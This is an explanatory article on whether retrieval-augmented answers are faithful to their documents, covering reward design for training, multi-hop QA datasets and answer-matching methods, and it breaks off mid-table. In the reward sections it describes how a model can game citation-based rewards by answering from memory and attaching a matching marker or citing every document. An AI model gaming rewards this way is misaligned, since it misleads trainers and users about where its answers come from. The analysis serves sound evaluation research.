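# Judging whether retrieval-augmented answers are faithful to their documents, and why external rewards often fail to

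## What it means for an answer to be faithful to retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds documents, and a language model is meant to use them to answer a question. The documents may come from an encyclopedia, the web or a company's private files. Industry uses RAG widely, but Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* that the search may return either supporting facts or irrelevant text that misleads the model. Even when the documents are good, the model can write an answer that does not come from them, and readers may not be able to tell from the wording.

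Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name together with a system in two parts. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turned each passage, and the incoming question, into a vector (a list of numbers) and picked the handful of passages whose vectors best matched the question's. A generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, then computed how probable an answer was given the question and each passage. The system added up these probabilities, giving more weight to passages that the retriever scored higher:

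p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages. The procedure is often simpler with later models. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023) put an instruction, four or eight retrieved passages and the question into a single prompt, which the model then continued. The retrieved documents in the model's input are called the context.

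The generator also uses model memory, which is what it learned in training (often called parametric knowledge). Answering from memory alone is called closed-book answering. The generator can still use memory when it has documents. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Memory and documents can also both contribute to a single phrase. When the system wrote about Hemingway, a passage naming *The Sun Also Rises* had most of the weight at the start of the title, and then the weights evened out across the passages. The same generator could complete the title without retrieval when given only the words "The Sun".

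Better search does not automatically make answers more faithful to the documents. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares 113 configurations of a RAG system on two scores: how highly the search step ranked the relevant passages, and how well the context supported the answer, as rated by an automatic grader. The correlation between them was −0.01. The ranking score therefore can't be used to infer the support score, though retrieval may still matter, because a pooled correlation can hide relationships within individual test sets.

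### Faithfulness and correctness

An answer is faithful if the retrieved documents support everything in it, whether or not the answer is true. Correctness means agreeing with the facts, and testers usually check it against a reference answer, the answer a dataset lists as right.

A document can support an answer that uses different wording. For summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts paraphrases and sound inferences from the document as supported. Guesses do not count as supported. In an example from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a text says that Bob's mother was born in New York. This does not support the claim that Bob was born there. If the text adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it does support the claim.

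An answer can have one of the two properties without the other. As an invented example, suppose someone asks what year the lighthouse at Orrin Bay began operating, and the true answer, which is also the reference answer, is 1887.

| Case | Context | Answer | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and correct | Harbour records that give 1887 | 1887 | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful to a wrong document | A tourist leaflet with the misprint 1878 | 1878 | Yes | No |
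| Correct from memory only | A page about the lighthouse keepers, with no date | 1887 | No | Yes |
| Neither | The same page about the keepers | 1901 | No | No |

The answer is "1887" whether the retrieved context is the harbour records or the page about the keepers. A grader who sees only that answer and the reference answer marks it right in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to look for the date in the context.

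More formally, Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, classify a statement as supported, contradicted or undetermined by a given body of evidence, and treat its truth as a separate question. The page about the keepers leaves "1887" undetermined, and the leaflet contradicts it, even though 1887 is correct.

Longer answers rarely fit one row of the table. In an example from Adlakha and colleagues, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, was asked where the band One Direction is from. It answered London, England, which matches the reference answer, and added Mullingar, a town in Ireland. The researchers accept the addition as true, but the passages in the context did not contain it, so the response was correct but only partly faithful. *Orbit AI* (2026), in an evaluation of question answering for companies, points out that a response that admits to missing evidence can be faithful and still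 count as incorrect if the question was answerable. A system that declined every question would make no unsupported claims, which is one reason to measure faithfulness alongside correctness.

Pushing a model to follow its documents also makes it more likely to accept their errors. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that earlier methods made models adhere less rigidly to memory but accept flawed documents blindly more often. In the lighthouse example, a model trained hard to follow its context will be more likely to repeat the leaflet's misprint.

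Joren and colleagues measured how often models answer correctly without adequate documents. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question, even a wrong one. They had a language model sort test questions by this criterion, and it was right on 93% of 115 human-labeled cases. The leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases where the context was insufficient. Correct answers remained common even after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without any documents, so memory alone doesn't fully explain them. Presumably a partial clue in the context sometimes completes what the model half remembers, and such answers fall between the rows of the table.

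The look-alike problem is harder when the harbour records are back in the context but the model still produces "1887" from memory. The answer is faithful by the definition above because the context supports it, even though the model didn't use the records. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the capital of Germany. A model's output is the same whether it takes "Berlin" from the document it cites or recalls "Berlin" from memory and attaches a document that happens to agree.

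Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the document is among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. They call support without the causal condition "correctness", so the literature uses "faithfulness" in two senses. It is clearer to use "faithfulness" for support and "dependence" for whether the document affected the statement.

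Their experiment suggests that the gap between support and dependence is real. They took short statements from the answers of Command R+, a model built for RAG, pasted them into other documents and ran the model again. Most statements were two to four tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), such as "Emperor penguin", and were not evidence for anything on their own. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had previously left uncited. The researchers take this as a sign that the model often generates an answer first and then cites documents with matching words. That reading is plausible but not the only possible one, because the pasting changed the input and the old statement reappeared in only 63–70% of the new answers. The experiment also tested only one model, from 2024.

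### Reasons for wanting faithful answers

A faithful answer can be false, but one reason to ask for faithfulness rather than just correctness is that users seldom have a reference answer. They do have the documents, and they can check an answer that rests on them. Wallat and colleagues concede that citations do not necessarily prevent errors, but citations make claims easier to verify, which matters a good deal in law and medicine.

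Another reason is that some facts, such as the terms of a company's contracts, are missing from the model's memory or are there in an outdated form. Lewis and colleagues tested facts that change, using 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same system who held each office, once with Wikipedia as it stood in 2016 and once with the 2018 version. When the documents matched the year asked about, the system got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong year's documents, it got 12% or less. Replacing the documents updated the system without retraining the model, but this only works if answers follow the documents.

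Answers can also contain invented claims. Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare one-sentence summaries, most of them machine-written, with 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support, and over 90% of the material added from outside the article was wrong. The models were small by present standards, and a model that retains more facts will add more truths and fewer errors, so the 90% figure is not a reliable estimate for current systems.

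Maynez and colleagues accepted unsupported additions to a summary if they were true. One summary, for example, correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never gave the year. Accepting such additions seems reasonable for a news summary, but less so for a summary of a patient's file, where the reader can't quickly tell true additions from false ones.

### Rewards for RAG answers

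The difference between faithfulness and correctness matters in practice once a score is used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, each answer the model produces receives a number called a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

An external reward comes from outside the model being trained. It may come from a simple rule that compares words, or from a support checker, a model that estimates whether a passage supports a sentence. It may also come from an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade answers, or from a reward model, which has learned to score answers from people's preferences. An internal signal comes from the trained model's own probabilities or hidden states, such as its confidence in the words it produced. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, also mentions rewards based on a majority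 vote among the model's own answers. Internal signals need no outside grader, but confidence alone does not show where an answer came from. A model with a firm memory of 1887 may be just as confident when given the page about the keepers as when given the harbour records.

For RAG, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, give the usual external reward as a weighted sum:

reward = α × citation recall + β × answer match − η × length cost

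Answer match is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Citation recall is the share of supporting documents whose markers, such as "doc 1", appear in the answer. Supporting documents are those the dataset labels as containing the necessary evidence. The length penalty discourages rambling or repetition, and α, β and η set the weight of each part. In their comparison runs, Tan and colleagues weighted citations and answer match at 0.5 each and left out the length penalty. With those weights, an answer that contains the reference answer but cites only one of two supporting documents earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

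The formula doesn't measure whether the cited document supports the sentence next to the marker, or whether the rest of the answer has any support. A model could produce "1887" from memory, add the marker for the harbour records and receive the full reward. It could also include the marker for every document in the context, since extra citations don't lower recall.

### From rewards to training

A common way to train on such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces several answers to the same question with the same context, and the reward scores each of them. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, a number that measures the answer against the rest of its group:

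advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Implementations add a safeguard against division by zero. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how well an answer did compared with other answers to the same prompt.

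Take the lighthouse question again, with the harbour records in the context and answer match as the only reward. The model produces four answers:

- "1887."
- "1887, when the engineer Thomas Pell lit the lamp."
- "1897."
- "Eighteen eighty-seven."

The reference answer is the string "1887", so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, each reward lies 0.5 away from it, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The advantages are therefore about +1, +1, −1 and −1. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) notes that the result depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n gives advantages of ±0.87, with the same signs.

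The harbour records give only the date, so the answer that names Thomas Pell as the engineer has invented him, yet it gets the same +1 as the answer that gives only the date. Rane and colleagues explain that GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every token in it, so "Thomas Pell" receives the same training signal as "1887". "Eighteen eighty-seven" is both faithful and correct, but it receives the same −1 as the wrong year.

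Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all answers score alike. If only one of four answers had matched, its advantage would have been about +1.73, even if it had come from memory or luck. If all four had matched, every advantage would have been zero. Gupta and Joshi observe that groups with equal rewards give the model nothing to learn from, and this holds even if two of the four answers are based on the documents and the other two contain invented claims.

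Tan and colleagues make two complaints about external rewards, and the lighthouse group illustrates both. One is that these rewards often cannot measure faithfulness. A rule that checks for the reference answer and the right markers does not compare the remaining statements with the context, and it cannot detect whether the documents influenced the answer. A support checker has this problem to a lesser degree because it compares sentences with passages. Whether that is enough depends on how the checker errs, because GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts", as Gupta and Joshi write.

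The other complaint is that external rewards misjudge answers whose wording differs from the reference answer. Rejecting "Eighteen eighty-seven" is a false negative, because the answer is correct. Accepting a wrong answer is a false positive. A more tolerant matching rule could accept "Eighteen eighty-seven" but would still reward the answer with the invented engineer, so the two complaints need separate tests. In the human evaluation by Adlakha and colleagues, the strict exact match rule, which accepts only the reference answer with nothing added, rejected 78% of the responses that people had judged correct.

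## Choosing single-hop and multi-hop test questions

The meaning of a RAG score depends on the test questions. A question is a poor test of whether a model uses its documents if the model already remembers the answer. Researchers call a question single-hop if one passage is enough to answer it, and multi-hop if answering it requires linking facts from two or more passages. Seven public datasets recur in RAG studies. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) note in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* that most datasets of this kind score answers by exact match and token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

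### Single-hop datasets

*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, started from queries that several people had typed into Google within a short period. It kept queries of eight words or more that looked like questions and had a Wikipedia page among the top five search results. An annotator then read the page and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer inside it. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". The set has 307,373 training questions, 7,830 for development and 7,842 for testing. Annotators found a short answer or a yes/no answer for only 36% of the questions. The original task therefore includes noticing that a page has no answer, whereas RAG studies usually only compare a model's answer with the short one. Experts judged 84% of the short answers correct, so a model's correct answer is sometimes marked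 wrong.

TriviaQA contains 95,956 questions that quiz enthusiasts wrote for 14 trivia websites. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected the evidence afterwards by searching the web for each question, adding Wikipedia pages about the people and things it mentions, and keeping documents that contain the answer string. One question asks which 1961 commando film drew on the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A document can contain the answer, *The Guns of Navarone*, without supporting it, for instance if it only describes the film as a war film from 1961. An annotator who checked a sample found that the documents were enough to answer about 80% of the questions with Wikipedia evidence and 75% of those with web evidence. When the documents are not enough, a correct answer must come at least partly from memory or guesswork.

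PopQA covers obscure facts as well as famous ones. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) built it by sampling facts from Wikidata, a database that links subjects to objects through named relations, and turning each fact into a question. One question is "What is George Rankin's occupation?", and its answer is "politician". The set has about 14,000 questions, each with a popularity score based on views of the subject's Wikipedia page, so testers can compare answers about well-known subjects with answers about obscure ones.

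Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) took the questions in the biomedical set PubMedQA from the titles of research articles, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The model reads the article's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled 1,000 questions, another 61,200 are unlabelled, and 211,300 are machine-generated. The public leaderboard uses 500 of the expert-labelled questions, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025). *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses a variant in which the system has to search for evidence itself instead of being given the abstract. Answers are scored by accuracy. Random guessing among the three options gets about a third right, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the model read the text.

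### Multi-hop datasets and their evidence labels

To build *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) followed hyperlinks from the opening paragraph of one Wikipedia article to another article. They showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of both articles and asked for a question that required both paragraphs to answer. The linked article usually supplies the bridge entity, the person or thing that connects the paragraphs. They aimed for about a quarter of the questions to be comparisons, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. The set has 112,779 questions: 90,564 for training, 7,405 for development and two test sets of 7,405 each.

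One of the questions asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out. It takes two steps:

1. The paragraph about Mother Love Bone gives the frontman's name, Andrew Wood, and reports his death days before the planned release of *Apple*. Wood is the bridge entity.
2. The paragraph about the album *Return to Olympus* names Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer.

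The crowd workers also marked the five sentences that determine the answer in this case. The paragraphs containing them are the supporting documents. In the usual setting, the model also receives eight distractor passages, which a search step picked because their words resemble the question's. In a harder setting, the model has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million.

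These labels let Yang and colleagues score the evidence along with the answer. They multiply the precision of the answer by the precision of the chosen sentences, do the same for recall, and combine the two products:

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Suppose a model answers "Malfunkshun" and selects four sentences, three of which are among the five labelled ones. The answer has precision and recall of 1. The sentences have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6, so the joint F1 is about 0.67. Joint F1 is stricter than scoring the answer alone, but the model could still have answered from memory.

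2WikiMultiHopQA builds its questions from templates, while crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) combines Wikipedia text with Wikidata facts and adds a reasoning path to each question. One question is about the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*, and its path runs from the film to its director, Xawery Żuławski, and then to his mother, Małgorzata Braunek. Other questions hide the bridge entity by merging two relations into one, so that "father of the father" becomes "paternal grandfather". *ConRAG* (2026) counts 28 such rules. The dataset has 192,606 questions with ten paragraphs each, including 12,576 each for development and testing. *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (2021) describes scoring the answer, the supporting facts and the path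 by exact match and F1.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* from single-hop questions in five existing datasets. They linked these into chains or small branching structures of two to four hops, and had crowd workers phrase each as one question. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three hops: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and the currency there is the pound sterling. MuSiQue has 24,814 answerable questions, each with 20 paragraphs. The development set has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions. The original paper uses F1 to score both the answer and the choice of supporting paragraphs, while *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses exact match and accepts the dataset's list of alternative names.

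MuSiQue labels whole paragraphs, whereas HotpotQA labels sentences. But MuSiQue also provides the sub-questions and their answers, as *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) points out. A tester can use these to find the hop where a model went wrong.

### Answering a multi-hop question from one passage

The Mother Love Bone question is easier than it looks. The paragraph about *Return to Olympus* also mentions that Wood was later in Mother Love Bone and died in 1990. A reader could guess Malfunkshun from that paragraph without reading anything about *Apple*.

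Yang and colleagues estimated that 6% of their development and test questions were single-hop. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that far more could be answered from a single passage. They had BERT, a Google language model from 2018, read each of the ten paragraphs separately, and took the answer from the paragraph where the model was most confident that it had found one. Although the model could not combine paragraphs, it reached an F1 of 67, compared with about 70 for the best multi-hop systems at the time. The researchers also gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students. The students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and another group, which did not see one of the two supporting paragraphs, scored 82.

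To find out why, Min and colleagues went through 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What the question required | Share |
|---|---|
| Both supporting paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors were too weak | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question was redundant | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question was never multi-hop | 8% |
| Unclear, because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

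One question with weak distractors asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the bonobo's former name there without reading about the reserve. These figures probably differ from the 6% estimate mostly because the methods differed. Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning behind a question, while Min and colleagues examined what a reader could do with the ten paragraphs provided.

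Min and colleagues then replaced the distractors with passages that had misled their model. Its F1 fell from 67 to 47 but recovered to 60 after training on the new kind of distractor, so harder distractors alone were not a lasting fix.

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) uses the term "disconnected reasoning" for reaching an answer without using one supporting fact to select another. Trivedi and colleagues explain why long chains don't prevent it. A model that gets each hop right with probability p gets a chain of k hops right with probability pᵏ. If it can guess the last hop without the earlier ones with probability r, its chance of success stays at r however long the chain is. With p = 0.9 and four hops, connected reasoning succeeds about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time does better. A good multi-hop question therefore needs r to be well below pᵏ.

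MuSiQue's filters try to bring r down. Take "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", which combines a question about the first president, Sam Nujoma, with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The researchers applied these checks:

- They had trained models answer the first sub-question without documents, and dropped it if the answers overlapped too much with the right one.
- They removed Nujoma's name from the second sub-question and gave models its supporting paragraph among nine distractors. They dropped the question if the models could still find the answer and the right paragraph. Only 26.5% of second sub-questions passed.
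- They drew distractors from paragraphs that support other questions, so that supporting paragraphs do not stand out by their style.
- They divided the questions so that training and test sets share no sub-question, sub-answer or supporting paragraph.

The filters were effective against the models of the time. A model restricted to one paragraph scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. Without filtering the sub-questions, it would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue. When the questions were divided at random, the one-paragraph model reached 85.1, and a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question reached 69.5, compared with 3.4 on the real MuSiQue.

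The same experiments reveal a weakness in the evidence labels. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model that never saw the question identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0. It reached 67.6 on HotpotQA and zero on MuSiQue. A high evidence score on 2WikiMultiHopQA may therefore mean only that the model has learned what supporting paragraphs look like.

Redundant questions cause the opposite problem for the citation reward that Tan and colleagues describe. If one paragraph supports the whole answer but the dataset labels two as supporting, a model that cites only the paragraph it needed gets a citation recall of 0.5. Citing the second would raise the reward without adding support for the answer.

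MuSiQue also has a version in which each question appears twice, once with paragraphs that are enough to answer it and once with paragraphs that lack the answer to one sub-question. A model gets credit for a pair only if it correctly judges which version is answerable. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the strongest multi-hop model from 52.3 to 34.8. The pairs are also useful for testing newer models, because a model that answers the incomplete version correctly must have relied on memory or a guess for at least one step.

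### What accuracy on these sets shows about faithfulness

If the context contains all the supporting documents and the answer is marked wrong, the model has failed to use them properly, unless the reference answer or the matching rule is wrong. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because it may come from memory or, on the multi-hop sets, from a shortcut that needs only one document.

A model could well answer from memory, because Wikipedia is a standard part of the training data for language models. Six of the seven datasets draw on Wikipedia or Wikidata, so a model may have been trained on the supporting passages, and possibly on the published questions and answers. Popular facts are the most likely to be remembered. *When Not to Trust Language Models* cites earlier work in which models did better on questions whose subject and answer appeared together more often in the training text.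 PopQA's popularity scores are useful because a correct answer about an obscure person is less likely to come from memory, though it still can, and larger models remember more obscure facts.

MuSiQue's first filter has the same limitation. It removed sub-questions that 2021 models could answer without documents, and a model given only the question scored 4.6 F1 on the finished set. Current models have memorized much more. Tan and colleagues' final model correctly answered 27.9% of a mixed test set closed-book (without documents), although that set includes yes/no/maybe questions, where guessing helps. Subtracting closed-book accuracy from accuracy with documents roughly estimates how much the documents contribute.

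Retrieved passages contribute little to the answers to many questions. Dado and colleagues compared Falcon3-10B's answers with and without retrieved passages on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Retrieval improved the answers on average, but the gain was close to zero for a large share of questions and negative for more than 30% of the HotpotQA questions. Their measure counts even slight declines in similarity to the reference answer, so not all of that 30% are outright errors. Still, a model could answer many of these questions without using its documents and lose hardly any points.

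### How current studies combine the sets

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tests a model with only 0.8 billion parameters that runs its own Wikipedia searches. The 51,713 test questions come from seven benchmarks: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Training on MuSiQue with GRPO raised average exact match from 9.2% to 35.2% in the best run. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same questions they report results on, so the 35.2% is somewhat too high. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so one of Bamboogle's 125 two-hop questions counts for about as much as 114 PopQA questions.

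RagQALeaderboard, which Tan and colleagues use, has six question sets: TriviaQA, PopQA, PubMedQA and the three large multi-hop sets. The model is given 30 documents with each question instead of searching for them. The original multi-hop sets supply only 10 or 20 paragraphs, so the model has more irrelevant text to sort through here. Tan and colleagues report their RagQALeaderboard results alongside those from PRGB, a separate test of faithfulness.

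The table gives percentage scores from both studies. The middle column shows results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Tan and colleagues trained with their combined reward for correctness and use of documents. The last column shows results for a much larger Qwen3 model as released. Neither model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Dataset | Jayadas and colleagues, best run, exact match (September 2026) | Tan and colleagues, trained 30B model, accuracy (March 2026) | Qwen3-235B as released, accuracy (March 2026) |
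|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.3 | – | – |
| TriviaQA | 53.1 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| PopQA | 37.0 | 94.4 | 87.6 |
| PubMedQA | – | 78.0 | 53.2 |
| HotpotQA | 35.9 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.5 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
| MuSiQue | 16.1 | 70.5 | 65.3 |
| Bamboogle | 39.2 | – | – |

The two studies are not comparable because they use different models, scoring and ways of giving the model documents, but MuSiQue is the hardest multi-hop set in each. Jayadas and colleagues read some of the failed answers and most often saw the model fail to identify the bridge entity, though they did not count these failures.

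The larger Qwen3 model does worse on PopQA than on TriviaQA, while the trained model does about equally well on both. This would be consistent with the trained model having learned to rely on documents when it remembers little about a subject. But most of the improvement appeared after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers (92.2% on PopQA), before any reinforcement learning, and learning the expected answer format may account for part of it. Format clearly matters on PubMedQA, where the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 17.6%. That is well below random guessing, which suggests that many of its answers were not a usable yes, no or maybe.

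### Choosing questions for a test

The number of hops should depend on what the test is for. Natural Questions or PopQA is enough for a help desk whose users ask about one page at a time. MuSiQue is better than HotpotQA for testing whether a model links passages, and its scores are worth reporting by number of hops. One of the 2021 models, which solved the sub-questions one by one, scored 57.9 F1 on two-hop, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop questions, roughly the decline expected if errors add up. Another scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops, which may mean it skipped some of them.

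A model is less likely to have memorized rare facts, so the PopQA questions about the least popular entities test its use of documents better than TriviaQA does. Questions about private documents, or documents written after the model's training ended, are better still, but someone has to write them and their reference answers.

Evidence labels are needed to score citations and to run experiments that remove the supporting documents. The three large multi-hop sets have them, and the long answers in Natural Questions serve nearly the same purpose. TriviaQA's documents are only known to contain the answer string, except in a checked subset of 1,975 examples. Even good labels can miss passages that also support the answer, so removing only the labelled passages may leave evidence in place.

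Finally, a tester should check whether the test questions overlap with the training data. Tan and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so their scores on those two sets are weaker evidence of performance on new kinds of questions than their scores on the other four. Jayadas and colleagues trained only on MuSiQue and describe the other six benchmarks as strictly outside the training distribution. That is doubtful for Natural Questions, because it is one of the five datasets from which MuSiQue took its sub-questions. Even MuSiQue's own training and development sets may overlap slightly. *Compositional Self-Improvement* excluded 22 training questions because they matched a development question or one of its sub-questions. A tester should therefore compare sub-questions, answers and passages across the training and test sets, since a search for identical full questions would miss most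 of this overlap.

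## Deciding whether an answer matches the reference answer

After a model answers the test questions, the tester has to decide which answers agree with the references. People are good at this, but a test can produce tens of thousands of answers, so most studies use a rule that compares words, a small trained classifier or an LLM judge. All three measure whether an answer is correct, not whether it is faithful to the retrieved documents.

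### Three rules that compare words

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to any of the reference answers and 0 otherwise. Substring match gives 1 if the answer contains any of them. Programs usually normalize both texts first by converting them to lower case and deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so "The Beatles." and "beatles" match exactly.

Token F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. The combination simplifies to:

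token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts.

Suppose the question is when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, and the reference answer is "1995". A model answers "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". Not counting "the", the model's answer has seven words and shares one with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (7 + 1) = 0.25.

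| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1995 or 1996 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nineteen ninety-five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full sentence is correct, but exact match rejects it, and token F1 gives it half the score of "1995 or 1996", which names two years. Substring match accepts both, as well as "not in 1995". If the reference is "no", a simple version of the rule also accepts "I don't know", because "know" contains "no". Matching only whole words prevents this last error but not the others.

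### Trained equivalence models

A classifier can learn from people which differences in wording matter. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, asked whether an answer could take the place of the reference. By their definition it can if, given the question and the passage, it meets two conditions:

- It contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains.
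- It adds nothing misleading and no excessive, superfluous detail.

This kind of equivalence works in one direction only. One question asks what weather is typical of Southern California, other than many sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain", and a model answered "rain". The answer leaves out the important word, yet its token F1 is 0.67. Swapping the answer and the reference would give the same F1, because the formula treats both texts alike. Equivalence also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question already asks which teachers are retiring.

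Raters applied the definition to several models' answers on SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are excerpts from a passage. Of the answers that were not identical to the reference, they judged 55% equivalent to it, so exact match rejected more good answers than bad ones. The share could well differ for language models that write freely, since excerpts leave less room for rewording.

Bulian and colleagues then trained BEM, a version of BERT that reads the question, the reference and the answer and predicts the raters' verdict. It agreed with the raters on about 90% of new pairs. Token F1 agreed on 76% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 83% with a better-chosen cut-off, and exact match agreed on 55%. Because BEM learned from excerpts, it tends to accept an answer that adds a middle name or a more precise date, even if the answering model invented the addition, which is a weakness when judging RAG answers.

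*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) takes its rules for judging answers from quiz competitions, which have had to settle disputes over answers for decades. Well-known aliases count as correct. Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation. An answer may give less detail than the reference if it keeps the essential part, or more if the extra detail contradicts nothing. Irrelevant or inaccurate additions make an answer wrong.

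Their classifier first predicts the type of question (who, when, where and so on) and which rule applies. It then combines these predictions with the answer's precision, recall and token F1. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have an F1 of 0.5, but the classifier can accept the alias and reject the incomplete date. It grades 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120 in 2024. However, the classifier contains little general knowledge and may fail to match "chilly" with "cold". Models that compare the meanings of words can make the opposite mistake and score "king" and "queen" as nearly the same.

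### Twelve models under human review

An LLM judge needs no special training. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the answer to be judged, with an instruction to decide whether that answer is correct. The judge can use general knowledge, for instance that Peking and Jicheng are both former names of Beijing.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared such judges with people when most question-answering systems still gave very short answers. They collected answers from 12 models to 301 questions from the short-answer version of Natural Questions. Ten models used Wikipedia passages. The other two were versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT that answered without retrieved passages, one given only the question and the other also given 64 example questions with answers. Two annotators judged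 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which model had written them, and could use a search engine to find evidence. A third person settled the 202 answers on which they disagreed.

The table shows the percentage of answers that each method accepted for four of the models.

| Model | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
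| InstructGPT, with examples | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR², best by exact match | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |

InstructGPT, tested with and without examples, took the last two places by exact match. When people graded the answers, the version with examples came first and the other tied for fourth. The examples raised accuracy by only about four points by human judgment but by much more under exact match, probably because the model learned from them to answer briefly.

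Kamalloo and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare each method's ranking of the models with the human ranking. τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. It was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for token F1, 0.70 for BEM, 0.75 for InstructGPT as judge and 0.79 for GPT-4 as judge. Ignoring ties, exact match put about 62% of the pairs in the same order as the human ranking, and GPT-4 about 90%.

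The researchers also sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had rejected:

| Reason for the mismatch | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
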